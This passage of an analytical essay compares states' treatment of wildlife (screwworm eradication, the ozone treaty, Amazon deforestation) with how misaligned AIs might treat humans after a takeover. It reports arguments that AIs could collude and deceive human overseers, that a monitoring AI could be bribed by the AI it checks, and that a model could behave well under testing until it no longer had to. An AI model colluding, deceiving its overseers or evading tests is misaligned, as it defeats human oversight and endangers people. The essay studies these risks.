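ABC News' *What to know about the New World screwworm fly* (2026) reports that governments elsewhere largely shut down their programmes for breeding sterile flies. In 2023 the fly broke through. By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 infested animals and 2,850 human cases, according to Gibbs. Texas had its first case in June, and three American states had 128 cases by mid-November, according to *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* (Kite, 2026). A shortage of sterile flies is slowing the response, according to *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026).

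Ranchers hate the fly as much as ever, so the change was in how well people fought it. Warmer weather has also helped the fly, and the American and Mexican governments disagree about whether Mexico did enough to control the movement of cattle. Still, the case is close to the reverse of the fur seals. The fly nearly vanished from half its range when cooperation was strong and came back when cooperation weakened.

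Some scientists would like to eradicate the fly everywhere. It survives in most of South America, where ordinary sterile-fly campaigns would probably cost too much. Researchers have developed a strain in which female larvae die unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. A factory can then release only males, which need less radiation and compete better for mates. A *gene drive*, a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, could make the method cheaper still, though nobody has built one for this purpose.

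Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, asked whether people should ever use genome modification to eliminate a species. The group included ethicists, ecologists and geneticists. They concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely", and most of them found the case for eliminating the screwworm compelling. The screwworm causes slow, painful deaths, and its removal from North and Central America had no known serious effect on other species. They weighed this against whatever intrinsic value a species has just by being a species, which philosophers dispute.

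They were more cautious about two other kinds of animals people dislike. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, but health workers could eliminate the parasite that causes it without exterminating the mosquitoes that carry it. Rats and mice threaten rare birds on many islands, yet the group knew of nobody who would accept more than a negligible risk of wiping out the rodents worldwide. *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, a later comment on the article from The Hastings Center, added that "mere economic interest would not suffice" to justify an extinction.

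So at least some people who know how to destroy a species would hold back on principle, even when the species is a nuisance. But they have no power over the governments that run eradication campaigns. Kaebnick and colleagues also suspect that a dislike of parasites may influence their own judgement. They mention the condor louse, which conservationists treated as a pest and which died out during the effort to save the endangered California condor.

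### The ozone layer and European farms

States can also affect wildlife while pursuing other goals. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most harmful ultraviolet light. Fear of skin cancer did much to persuade them. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have stopped making and using nearly 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

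The protocol dealt with free-riding much as the fur seal treaty did. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. It helped that chemical companies soon had affordable substitutes. Strong ultraviolet light also harms plankton, plants and the eggs of some frogs, so the agreement protected a vast number of living things that the negotiators hardly discussed. The benefit wasn't wholly accidental, since the protocol's preamble mentions the environment, but wildlife was lucky that people also need the ozone layer to block ultraviolet light.

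Farmers and birds need different things from a field, and strong coordination between governments did not protect the birds. Western European governments have run a common farm policy since 1962, and for decades it guaranteed high prices, so farmers earned more by producing more. They removed hedges, drained wet meadows and sprayed more pesticide. The number of common farmland birds in Europe has fallen by more than half since 1980. Farmers outside the common policy intensified production too, so the policy does not explain the whole decline.

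The same union has coordinated well on habitat when its members wanted to. Its 1992 Habitats Directive obliges them to protect listed species and sites, and its court can fine those that don't. In 2017 Poland stopped most of the logging in Białowieża, one of the last ancient lowland forests in Europe, after the court threatened it with a fine of at least €100,000 a day. The biodiversity convention has no such penalty. But the European Union spends about a third of its budget on farming and around half a percent on LIFE, its main fund for nature and climate projects. Some of the farm money pays for conservation, but the gap still suggests that the members give farming priority over nature.

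### Brazil and its own forest

A government does not need a treaty to protect land it controls, so the Brazilian Amazon comes close to a test of what a state wants. Forest clearing fell steeply after 2004, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's first government introduced a plan against deforestation. President Jair Bolsonaro, who governed from 2019 to 2022, shelved the plan. Clearing rose by about 60% during his term and totalled more than 45,000 square kilometres.

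Lula revived the plan when he returned to office in 2023. In the year to July 2026, the forest lost 3,335 square kilometres, the least since records began in 1988, according to *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (ABC News, 2026). *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* (Neves, 2026) reports that this was 42% less than in the previous year.

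Enforcement against illegal clearing was weak under Bolsonaro because the people in charge did not want it to be strong. Brazil had the same satellites throughout, but officials stopped penalising the illegal clearing that the satellites detected, then started again after the government changed. Weak enforcement is therefore not a rival explanation for the clearing.

Poverty doesn't explain the swings well either. Márcio Astrini, who heads a network of Brazilian environmental groups, points out that farmers have set production and export records while clearing has fallen. World prices do matter, and cheaper soybeans probably helped slow clearing in the mid-2000s. Rich places also clear land. In the Australian state of Queensland, landowners cleared nearly 400,000 hectares in 2015/16, more than twice as much as four years earlier, after the state relaxed its rules.

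In some countries, however, poverty is a much better explanation than either free-riding or indifference. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, most of the forest clearing is done by small farmers who have few other ways to feed their families, and the government has little power to stop them and little money to offer them an alternative. A state in this position could lose its forest even if it cared a great deal about it.

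Brazil also treats its own ecosystems differently, giving much more protection to the Amazon, which is famous worldwide, than to the Cerrado. The Cerrado is a savanna south and east of the Amazon, about half the forest's size and extremely rich in plants. Brazilian law requires landowners in the Amazon forest to leave 80% of their land uncleared, but only 20% in most of the Cerrado. In the year to July 2026, satellite alerts marked 5,119 square kilometres of clearing in the Cerrado and 2,874 in the Amazon, according to NovoEste's *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (2026). Besides being less famous, the Cerrado is good for soybeans, and most of its clearing is on private land, which is harder to regulate than public forest.

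Brazil's losses are partly related to cooperation. The Amazon stores carbon and sustains rainfall far beyond the country's borders, so other states have a reason to help pay to protect it. Norway paid more than a billion dollars into Brazil's Amazon Fund, and Germany also contributed. But Bolsonaro's government wanted to open up the forest and was willing to lose this money. In 2019 it dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and the donors froze their payments until Lula returned to office.

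Fire, logging and drought have damaged about 40% of the Amazon, and in recent years this damage has outpaced clearing. No Brazilian government can prevent droughts that other countries' emissions make worse. Free-riding among states explains this part of the problem well, and a better climate agreement would help the forest even if nobody came to care more about its wildlife.

### What coordination changes

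Free-riding seems to do most harm to animals that cross borders or live in waters that no state owns, such as the fur seals. On land, what governments want probably matters more. The swings in Brazil were too large and too closely tied to the country's own policies for a weak treaty to explain them. This supports the premise that people protect wildlife only as far as they value it, but imperfectly, because some governments can't enforce their wishes and others bear costs that the rest of the world should share.

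Better coordination therefore helps the parties get what they already want, whether that protects wildlife or harms it, and it helps most with goals they can do little about alone. A rancher can profit from clearing a field without anyone else's agreement. But someone who is glad that jaguars exist can do very little alone to protect them, and a farmer can do very little alone to get rid of a fly that keeps crossing the border. So coordination can save a species that many people care about a little, or wipe out one that many people dislike. But if the parties together value a species less than the land it lives on, even perfect coordination gives them no reason to save it.

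## Do humans stand to AIs as wildlife stands to states?

Whether the record on wildlife should worry humans depends on the fourth premise of the argument from wildlife treaties, that humans would stand to AIs as wildlife stands to states. The comparison is much weaker while AIs still need people than it would be if they no longer did. It could be too pessimistic, because humans have advantages that whales never had, or too optimistic, because AIs might lack some of the reasons people have for sparing whales.

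### Agreements that humans could not join

Yudkowsky gives the main argument for the comparison in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for pessimism about AI. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He argues that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. They could examine each other's code to work out who would keep a promise, but humans couldn't reliably follow such reasoning.

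An AI might promise never to use a new weapon against anyone who can check its code and has verifiably made the same promise. Other AIs could qualify for this protection, but humans could not, because they cannot check the AI's code or open their own minds to inspection. The AIs could exclude humans without disliking them, just as governments can make treaties that whales cannot sign without disliking whales.

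Yudkowsky adds that people could not protect themselves by having one AI watch another. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs tiny machines for humans, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain by deceiving the humans.

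Other researchers are less sure. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory commented on Yudkowsky's list. They were especially divided over his claim that many AIs could behave as one. Only one respondent commented on the twenty superintelligences, rating the claim "unclear" and doubting that it raised an unusually hard problem beyond the general one of building a helpful AI that accepts correction. Such an AI could read the other AIs' code and negotiate on people's behalf, but like the guardian of a river, it would achieve little unless the others had to listen.

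Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AIs can verify one another. Today's models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, and an AI could show its rivals one program while running another. If superintelligences can't solve these problems, they will have to rely on inspections, reputation and the threat of retaliation, as states do. Humans could join such agreements if they had something to offer or some way to retaliate.

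### Trade, property and threats

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. The usual explanation, that ants have nothing people couldn't make or take for themselves, is broadly wrong on this view. Ants could do useful work in spaces too small for human hands, and people might gladly pay them in food, but nobody can explain the job to an ant. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, which weakens the argument, sometimes made, that AIs won't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants.

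Economists can add David Ricardo's 1817 principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. For example, an AI might be able to make 100 computer chips or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can make one chip or ten meals. For each meal the AI cooks, it makes one fewer chip. If it instead buys ten meals from the person for five chips, it ends up with five more chips than if it had cooked them itself, and the person gets five chips for an hour's work instead of one.

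Yudkowsky replies that comparative advantage doesn't stop the stronger side from taking what the weaker side owns. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his remark that Ricardo's law didn't guarantee that horses would stay out of glue factories once cars arrived. Nor did it guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. If a person's work is worth $1,000 a year to an AI, but solar panels on the land that feeds the person would earn the AI $5,000, the AI gains more by taking the land, unless somebody can stop it.

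The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to 3 million by 1960. Humans are better placed than those horses were. Horses supplied little but muscle, which engines replaced almost completely, while people do many kinds of work, can learn to use new machines and own nearly everything. But even if AIs always leave people something useful to do, that work could pay too little to live on.

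Property could support people whose work is worth little. Retired people couldn't defend their savings by force, yet workers don't seize them, partly because a law that allowed it would threaten everyone else's savings too. AIs that owned property under the same laws might respect human property for the same reason. But they could also agree on new laws that protected only AIs' property, much as colonial governments often upheld settlers' titles to land and ignored the claims of the people already living there.

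Humans can also fight, so AIs that tried to take things from them would suffer losses. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose, for example, that the two sides dispute resources worth 100, that the AIs have a 60% chance of winning them all in a war, and that each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. The AIs can then expect a net gain of 50 from war, and the humans 30. Both sides would therefore do better under any agreement that gives the AIs between 50 and 70 and the humans the rest.

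A shift in power can lead to war. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95% and their cost of fighting falls to 1, they will accept nothing below 94. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight early, while they can still expect 30. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, and also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic institutions. He limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power, because such bargaining models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills".

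Humans have bargaining power that whales never had, since whalers never needed the whales' consent, but this power may be temporary. It is greatest now, while people still run the power stations and the courts, and they could use it to slow AI development or set conditions on it.

### Choosing what the AIs want

Humans also have a part in forming AIs' values, whereas whales had none in forming those of whalers. Humans choose the text that AI models learn from, reward the behaviour they like and test the result. If they succeed in giving AIs a lasting concern for people, the premise fails, because human wishes will have shaped the values of the AIs that make the agreements.

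Goldstein gives two technical reasons why training may instil something else. People may reward the wrong behaviour, because it is hard to define a reward that matches exactly what they want. Or an AI may learn a goal that fits the training examples but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. He cites Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. It seemed to have learned to go right, which in training would have looked the same as learning to get the coin.

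An AI that people trained to look after them might likewise have learned to win their approval instead. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour while people can judge the results, but an AI that can deceive people could win their approval without looking after them. Testing helps less than it did in the video game, because an AI that understood the test could behave well until it no longer had to.

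Even imperfect training might leave an AI with some concern for humans, whereas whales instilled none in whalers. Whether a little concern would be enough depends on how much the AI would have to give up to act on it.

### Air, water and farmland

AIs share fewer physical needs with humans than humans share with wildlife, and in that respect they could be more dangerous to humans than states are to wildlife. People breathe the same air as wolves and need rivers, soil and insects to feed themselves. When governments protected the ozone layer, largely for human health, they also protected plankton and frogs. Machines need electricity, metals and cooling, but they don't need pollinators or oxygen. Coordinating AIs could therefore maintain the conditions they need while making the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

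*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story much like Critch's earlier one about automated companies, except that the robots also gain legal rights. Humans become a small minority of customers and voters, so they can't stop solar panels from spreading over the farmland once the panels are more profitable than crops. Most people starve, although they can still speak and some still own robots.

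At first, AIs would depend on human workers to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and the workers would need to eat. This would give AIs an indirect reason to preserve farmland, just as people have an indirect reason to preserve the insects that pollinate their crops. That reason would disappear once robots could do the workers' jobs.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Wildlife treaties are an unrepresentative sample of how humans deal with other species, because governments mostly write them about species that people hunt, trade or endanger. Many other relations between stronger and weaker species involve no such harm. Some are *mutualism*, in which both sides gain, as when farmers keep bees to pollinate their crops. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch. Others are *conflict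 avoidance*, in which each side could hurt the other but does better by staying away, as swimmers do with jellyfish. The most common is probably *indifference*. People hardly ever think about plankton, and most plankton aren't harmed as a result.

An optimist can argue from this that humans and misaligned AIs would probably settle into one of these relations too. Greater power would make it easier for AIs to destroy humans, but also easier to trade with or avoid them. So there is no reason to assume that more powerful AIs would be more likely to destroy humans.

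But counting harmless relations doesn't show which kind humans would have with AIs. People are indifferent to both plankton and rainforest insects. Plankton are fairly safe because people rarely want the water they live in for anything else, but many rainforest insects have died out because people wanted the land. New technology can also turn a harmless relation into a deadly one, as steamships and explosive harpoons did for blue whales. Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment either. People keep more than 20 billion chickens, most of them in conditions that few people would say benefit the chickens.

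The three categories are more helpful for showing what the wildlife comparison assumes. It assumes that AIs would want what humans live on and that humans could do little to deter them from taking it. Plankton might be a better comparison than elephants if AIs wanted little from the Earth, and bees might be better if AIs still needed human skills.

### What one species can show

Humans run every state, so the 185 parties to CITES are not independent tests of how powerful beings treat weaker ones. Their delegates share the same basic emotions and needs, and many have read the same scientific advice. For predicting how another kind of mind would behave, the whole record of wildlife treaties is closer to a single case.

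A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of what a single case is worth. If someone starts with no information and then sees a result s times in n trials, the rule puts the probability of seeing it next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that a dominant kind of mind will protect weaker beings only as far as it values them is one half before any trials. If humanity counts as one trial, and it behaved this way, the probability that the next dominant kind of mind will do the same is two-thirds. This may be too high, because the rule treats the trials as alike, and nobody knows how closely AIs will resemble humans in this respect.

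Some of the lessons apply even if AIs don't resemble states. The sole owner in Clark's model kills off slow-breeding whales because that is more profitable than conserving them, and the same calculation holds for any decision-maker with a high discount rate and little regard for living whales. But an AI may have no equivalent of the feelings that made people buy records of whale song. Norwegians and Australians disagree about whaling despite being the same species, so minds that arose in a completely different way could differ from ours far more, and could be kinder or crueller.

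Today's language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up people's attitudes to weaker creatures. Researchers have begun to test how these models treat animals.

### How current models treat animals

In 2025 Kanepajs and colleagues introduced AnimalHarmBench, a test of whether language models write things that could encourage harm to animals. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 general scenarios. Each scenario had to make sense for every animal, so the test left out questions about eggs or milk. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* measures how models reason about animal welfare. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related set of 26 questions, written alongside attempts to train compassion into a model. A model that refuses to discuss animals gets a poor score.

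To test whether models stick to their stated views, Luong and colleagues wrote 1,088 conversations that begin with an everyday question, such as which citrus-spraying bark collar to buy for a dog. The user then asks directly about the animal's welfare and argues against the model's answer three times. Across seven models, scores were highest for pets, lower for wild animals, and lowest for farmed animals and invertebrates, an order of sympathy that many people share. These scores are not very reliable. Another AI model assigned them, and they averaged 0.27 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of three human experts, who hardly agreed with each other.

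A model's actions may also differ from what it writes. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Each of the 13 scenarios offered at least one outing that exploits animals, such as a bullfight in Seville, and several that don't. An agent choosing at random would have picked a harmless outing 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time, and the two worst about 19%.

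The researchers made the harmful outing the closest match to the customer's request, so these scores may reflect obedience to customers more than indifference to animals. When the instructions described the agent's employer as a company that cares about animals, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models were also more careful about activities that people often criticise. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. The pattern is uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that models learn their concern for animals from public debate.

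In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), sparing an animal usually means giving something up, much as it does in the hunting model. Nine AI models each drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel. Hitting a rock carried a ten-unit penalty, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so none misunderstood the controls.

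One version of the instructions said that the team would be scored on its crops, its teamwork and its morality, but didn't define morality or mention how to treat animals. The other version left morality out. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal. It omits Claude Sonnet 5, whose rate was 17.8% when the instructions mentioned morality, because its reasoning was effectively switched off in the run that left morality out.

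| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The first six models reason before they answer, and the moral instruction made a large difference to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 went round a pig it described as "a living creature" when given the instruction, but drove on without it, calling the pig "just an obstacle". Just four lines about how the tractor worked weakened the instruction's effect, raising the rate at which Sonnet 5 drove on from about 3% to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%.

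Some models spared fewer animals when swerving used more fuel. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving used one unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used eight. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when swerving used the most fuel. It also harvested the most corn, so sparing animals didn't have to reduce the harvest.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property. However, no model gave this reason, and some of the wild animals, such as mice, are pests. Luong and colleagues had found the opposite in conversation, where models defended wild animals more firmly than farmed ones. This may be because a pig is an asset to a farmer but food to someone planning dinner. If so, the models were following human priorities in both settings, and those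 priorities depend on how people use the animal.

All this is weak evidence about how powerful AIs would treat humans. Companies train their models to help people and probably make much less effort to teach them to spare opossums, so the results may make AIs look more dangerous to humans than they are. The results may also make AIs look safer than they are, because a model can behave well when it knows what its examiners want. When Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the treatment of animals would count towards their score, both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals.

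The tests also leave out the coordination that the argument is about. The models were carrying out tasks people had set and had no land or power of their own to protect. The two tractors in each harvest also ran on the same model. A closer test would have several AIs with different goals divide a territory where people lived, and measure how much the AIs left to those people.

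## How much would AIs have to care for humans to keep their habitat?

Humans might keep their habitat even if AIs cared about them very little. If AIs spread through space, leaving the Earth alone might mean giving up less than a billionth of everything they could ever own, and people already give wildlife a far larger share of what they have. So AIs that mostly wanted other things might spare humans out of *slight care*, a very small but real preference for the welfare of weaker beings. That depends on what exactly they care about, and on whether they would hold back while the Earth is still nearly all they have.

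### The case for slight care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why an AI that was wholly indifferent to humans would still destroy them. Plants and animals contain energy that it could burn. If it built solar collectors all around the Sun, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so getting rid of them could be easier than watching them for ever. (One commenter replied that several AI guards for every human would cost little compared with keeping the humans alive.)

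Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, doubts that AIs would be wholly indifferent to humans. In a comment on Soares's post, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against humans would decide whether an AI killed everyone.

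Christiano expects AIs to have a faint preference for helping humans, because humans have one for helping weaker creatures. Humans are the only minds of their kind that anyone has observed, and he thinks they would give up well over a millionth of their resources to help such creatures get what they want. As he reads Yudkowsky and Soares, they are about 90% sure that AIs would give up less than a trillionth, and he sees no good reason for such confidence. A mind with many untidy preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Giving away a millionth is also such a small handicap that competition would hardly eliminate the preference. AIs also learn from human writing, and people reward them for treating humans well.

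Yudkowsky argues that human kindness is a fluke, and lists about ten accidents that produced it, such as early humans' need to trade favours and their habit of understanding each other through empathy. Christiano thinks the list supports his own view, because if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds have probably had some helpful accidents too. But he finds one objection compelling. Human feelings evolved before people were clever enough to see through them, whereas companies keep training AIs as the AIs become clever. If kindness often made an AI do worse in training, it might eventually disappear.

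None of this makes Christiano an optimist. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

### What people spend on nature

To check his claim about humans, we can compare a millionth of the world's output in 2023 with the four sums in the table, which people spent on nature that year. World output was worth $105.7 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund figures in Statistics Times (2024), so a millionth of it was about $106 million. The sum for poorer countries comes from the UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025*, which counts more sources than the donors' own reports under the biodiversity convention. The other sums come from UNEP.

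| Spending in 2023 | Amount | Share of world output | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nature-based solutions | $220 billion | 0.21% | 2,080 |
| Governments' spending at home on biodiversity and landscapes | $82 billion | 0.08% | 780 |
| Biodiversity finance from richer to poorer countries | $16.8 billion | 0.016% | 160 |
| Foundations' grants for nature-based solutions | $271 million | 0.0003% | 2.6 |

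The largest figure overstates how much people care about wildlife, because it includes $66 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and $15 billion for treating wastewater. Even a new wetland may exist mainly to keep a town from flooding. Money sent abroad is a better sign of care, since most donors will never use the forests they pay for. Foundations get the least in return, and their grants come to only two or three millionths. That figure leaves out most of what individuals give to conservation charities, and it had fallen by 60% in two years.

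An older estimate suggests that the rough scale of conservation spending doesn't depend on UNEP's definitions. The Paulson Institute put it at $124 billion to $143 billion in 2019, about 0.15% of world output at the time. Christiano is therefore right that people give up more than a millionth, probably by a factor of hundreds. It is less clear whether they spend it on helping animals get what they want, as his argument requires.

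### Why species die out anyway

A 2017 study by Waldron and colleagues, cited in a Convention on Biological Diversity document, found that conservation investment had reduced biodiversity loss in 109 countries by a median of 29% between 1996 and 2008. But most of the loss still happened, because wildlife needs much more than people are willing to give.

UNEP estimates that meeting the world's targets for biodiversity, climate and land would require annual spending on nature-based solutions to reach $571 billion by 2030, or 0.5% of world output. The Paulson Institute estimated that reversing the decline in biodiversity would take $722 billion to $967 billion a year, around 1% of world output in 2019. More recently, the research firm BloombergNEF estimated the shortfall alone at $942 billion, and BusinessGreen reports that it has widened. The money going into activities that harm nature, including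 subsidies, comes to about 7% of world output.

The gap is even larger for land. A millionth of the world's land is about 150 square kilometres, slightly less than Liechtenstein. If people gave wildlife 0.2% of their land, the same share as they give of their income, wildlife would have an area about the size of Italy. The parties to the biodiversity convention think it needs 30%, and people want much of that land for food, timber and houses.

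Suppose c is the share of its resources that a power would give up for weaker beings, and k is the share that keeping their habitat would cost. The habitat is safe only if

c > k

For people and wildlife, c is perhaps 0.2% and k is between 0.5% and 30%, depending on whether k is measured in money or land. For AIs and humans, c might be much smaller than 0.2% and still be enough, if k were even smaller.

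*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs would have to care about humans only a little to preserve their habitat. It points out that the species now in danger are mostly those that take a lot of resources to preserve, while farmed animals suffer because people find them useful. AIs with mature technology would have no use for humans and could look after them with few resources. About four billion galaxies are within reach, so giving up a whole galaxy would mean giving up a quarter of a billionth of the total, and the Earth is one small planet in one of them.

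Some species die out because nobody gets round to saving them. Many of the birds and mammals closest to extinction would have been cheap to help, yet nearly two-thirds of them got no direct help.

### A billionth for the Earth

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much sparing humans would delay misaligned AIs that have seized nearly all power and are building industry as fast as they can. If the AIs had no reason to protect people, this growth would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive would slow the AIs down, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. They would lose something by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, but this happens over billions of years, so a month makes very little difference.

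| What the AIs preserve | Likely cost, as a share of their long-run resources |
|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Less than a billionth |
| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Less than preserving the environment |
| Digital copies of people's brains | About a trillionth, perhaps less |

To keep their habitat, humans would need AIs that cared about how people live as well as whether any survive. An AI that wanted only to keep humans in existence would have no reason to preserve rivers and forests if a shelter would do. The sole owner in the hunting model similarly killed 97% of the whales but kept enough for the species to survive. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes the suggestion that an AI unwilling to devote many resources to humans could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

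Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. The motive could be their own concern for people, or the hope of a reward from others who care, such as aliens they might meet later. He puts the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%. The chance that it both exists and suffices is then

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

He adjusts this for the possibility that AIs care much more than slightly, or don't want to expand quickly, and gets a 15% chance that industrial expansion wipes out humanity. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or drastically alter them, and another 5% for violence during the takeover. He estimates a 25% total chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and expects about half of the people now alive to die.

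Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the result depends heavily on the 85% chance of at least slight care. One commenter who found the reasoning sensible put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, which would lower the result from 70% to between 8% and 12%.

AIs might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations hardly ever do tiny, cheap tasks well when they are unrelated to their main work, though he thinks AIs might do better during a huge building programme. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the sunlight Earth needs would be worth as little to a spacefaring AI as a few dollars are to a billionaire, and billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. But a billionaire who did would soon face millions of requests, whereas AIs would have only one humanity to provide for, and they would know it well.

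### Care of the wrong kind

Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in precisely the right way, would give today's people a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that an AI would spend it that way. He and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

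An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares give conservation as an example in If Anyone Builds It. People campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention. Spending on conservation does favour attractive species. With better technology, people might also redesign some of the animals they preserved. The larvae of jewel wasps and botflies eat their hosts alive, and many people would want to alter these species so that they numbed the host first or laid their eggs in plants. An AI might similarly preserve humans but change them so that they no longer felt lonely or no longer made music.

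Christiano thinks this makes care sound much harder to get right than it is. When people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, most will try something else. AIs could ask humans what they want, and humans would say they don't want to be killed or remade. Soares replies that people's wishes are not very consistent, so they might agree to one small change after another and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI would keep humans and warp them rather than kill them.

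Soares also questions whether humans have the kind of care that Christiano attributes to them. Soares might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. People who feel this way want to improve fish, which is different from respecting what fish want.

Another participant, Oliver Habryka, doubts that an AI's kindness would survive long reflection. People once cared about spirits they believed made their crops grow, and stopped when their understanding of the world changed. An AI might likewise conclude that "existing weak beings" was a confused idea, and prefer to create new beings that suited it better. Christiano and Greenblatt find it implausible that humans would reach this conclusion about creatures that wanted to go on living.

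The treatment of animals gives some support to each side. The biologists who bred the Lord Howe woodhen were trying to save the bird, not to improve it. But people have remade the animals they are fondest of. Dogs descend from wolves, and breeders have given some of them such flat faces that they struggle to breathe. Unlike woodhens and dogs, humans can object in words, but that helps only if the AIs want to know what humans think, which is the kind of care Soares expects to be rare.

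Greenblatt counts an AI drastically changing people without their consent as death, so his 25% already includes the worst of these outcomes. He considers them unlikely, because an AI that thought carefully about its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the humans now alive.

### While the Earth is all they have

Preserving the Earth seems to require only a small share of what AIs might eventually own. But at first they would have only the Earth, and people live on flat, sunny land that would suit solar panels.

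The balance would change a great deal once the AIs reached the rest of the solar system. Sunlight spreads out in all directions, so at the Earth's distance D from the Sun it covers a sphere of area 4πD². A planet of radius R catches only what falls on a disc of area πR². With R at about 6,400 kilometres and D at about 150 million, the Earth's share is

πR² / 4πD² ≈ 0.00000000045

or a little under half a billionth. AIs that could collect the Sun's light elsewhere could let the Earth keep its share at almost no cost, even if they never left the solar system. Leaving the planet's rock and metal alone would cost more, since the Earth has about one part in 450 of the planets' total mass.

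A patient AI would not have to wait until then to treat the Earth as cheap. Sparing farmland would only delay its plans, and it would care little about a short delay. An impatient AI would count the delay as a serious loss. If it discounts the future at a yearly rate d, a delay of T years costs it a share of everything equal to

1 − e^(−dT), or roughly d × T

If an AI discounts the future at 5% a year, a modest rate for a business, a month's delay loses it about 0.4% of the value of what it would gain. It would then be giving up twice as large a share for humans as people spend on nature-based solutions. The loss falls to a millionth only if the discount rate is about 0.001% a year. Greenblatt therefore makes an exception for impatient AIs. He adds that they would have less to gain from a takeover and might be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

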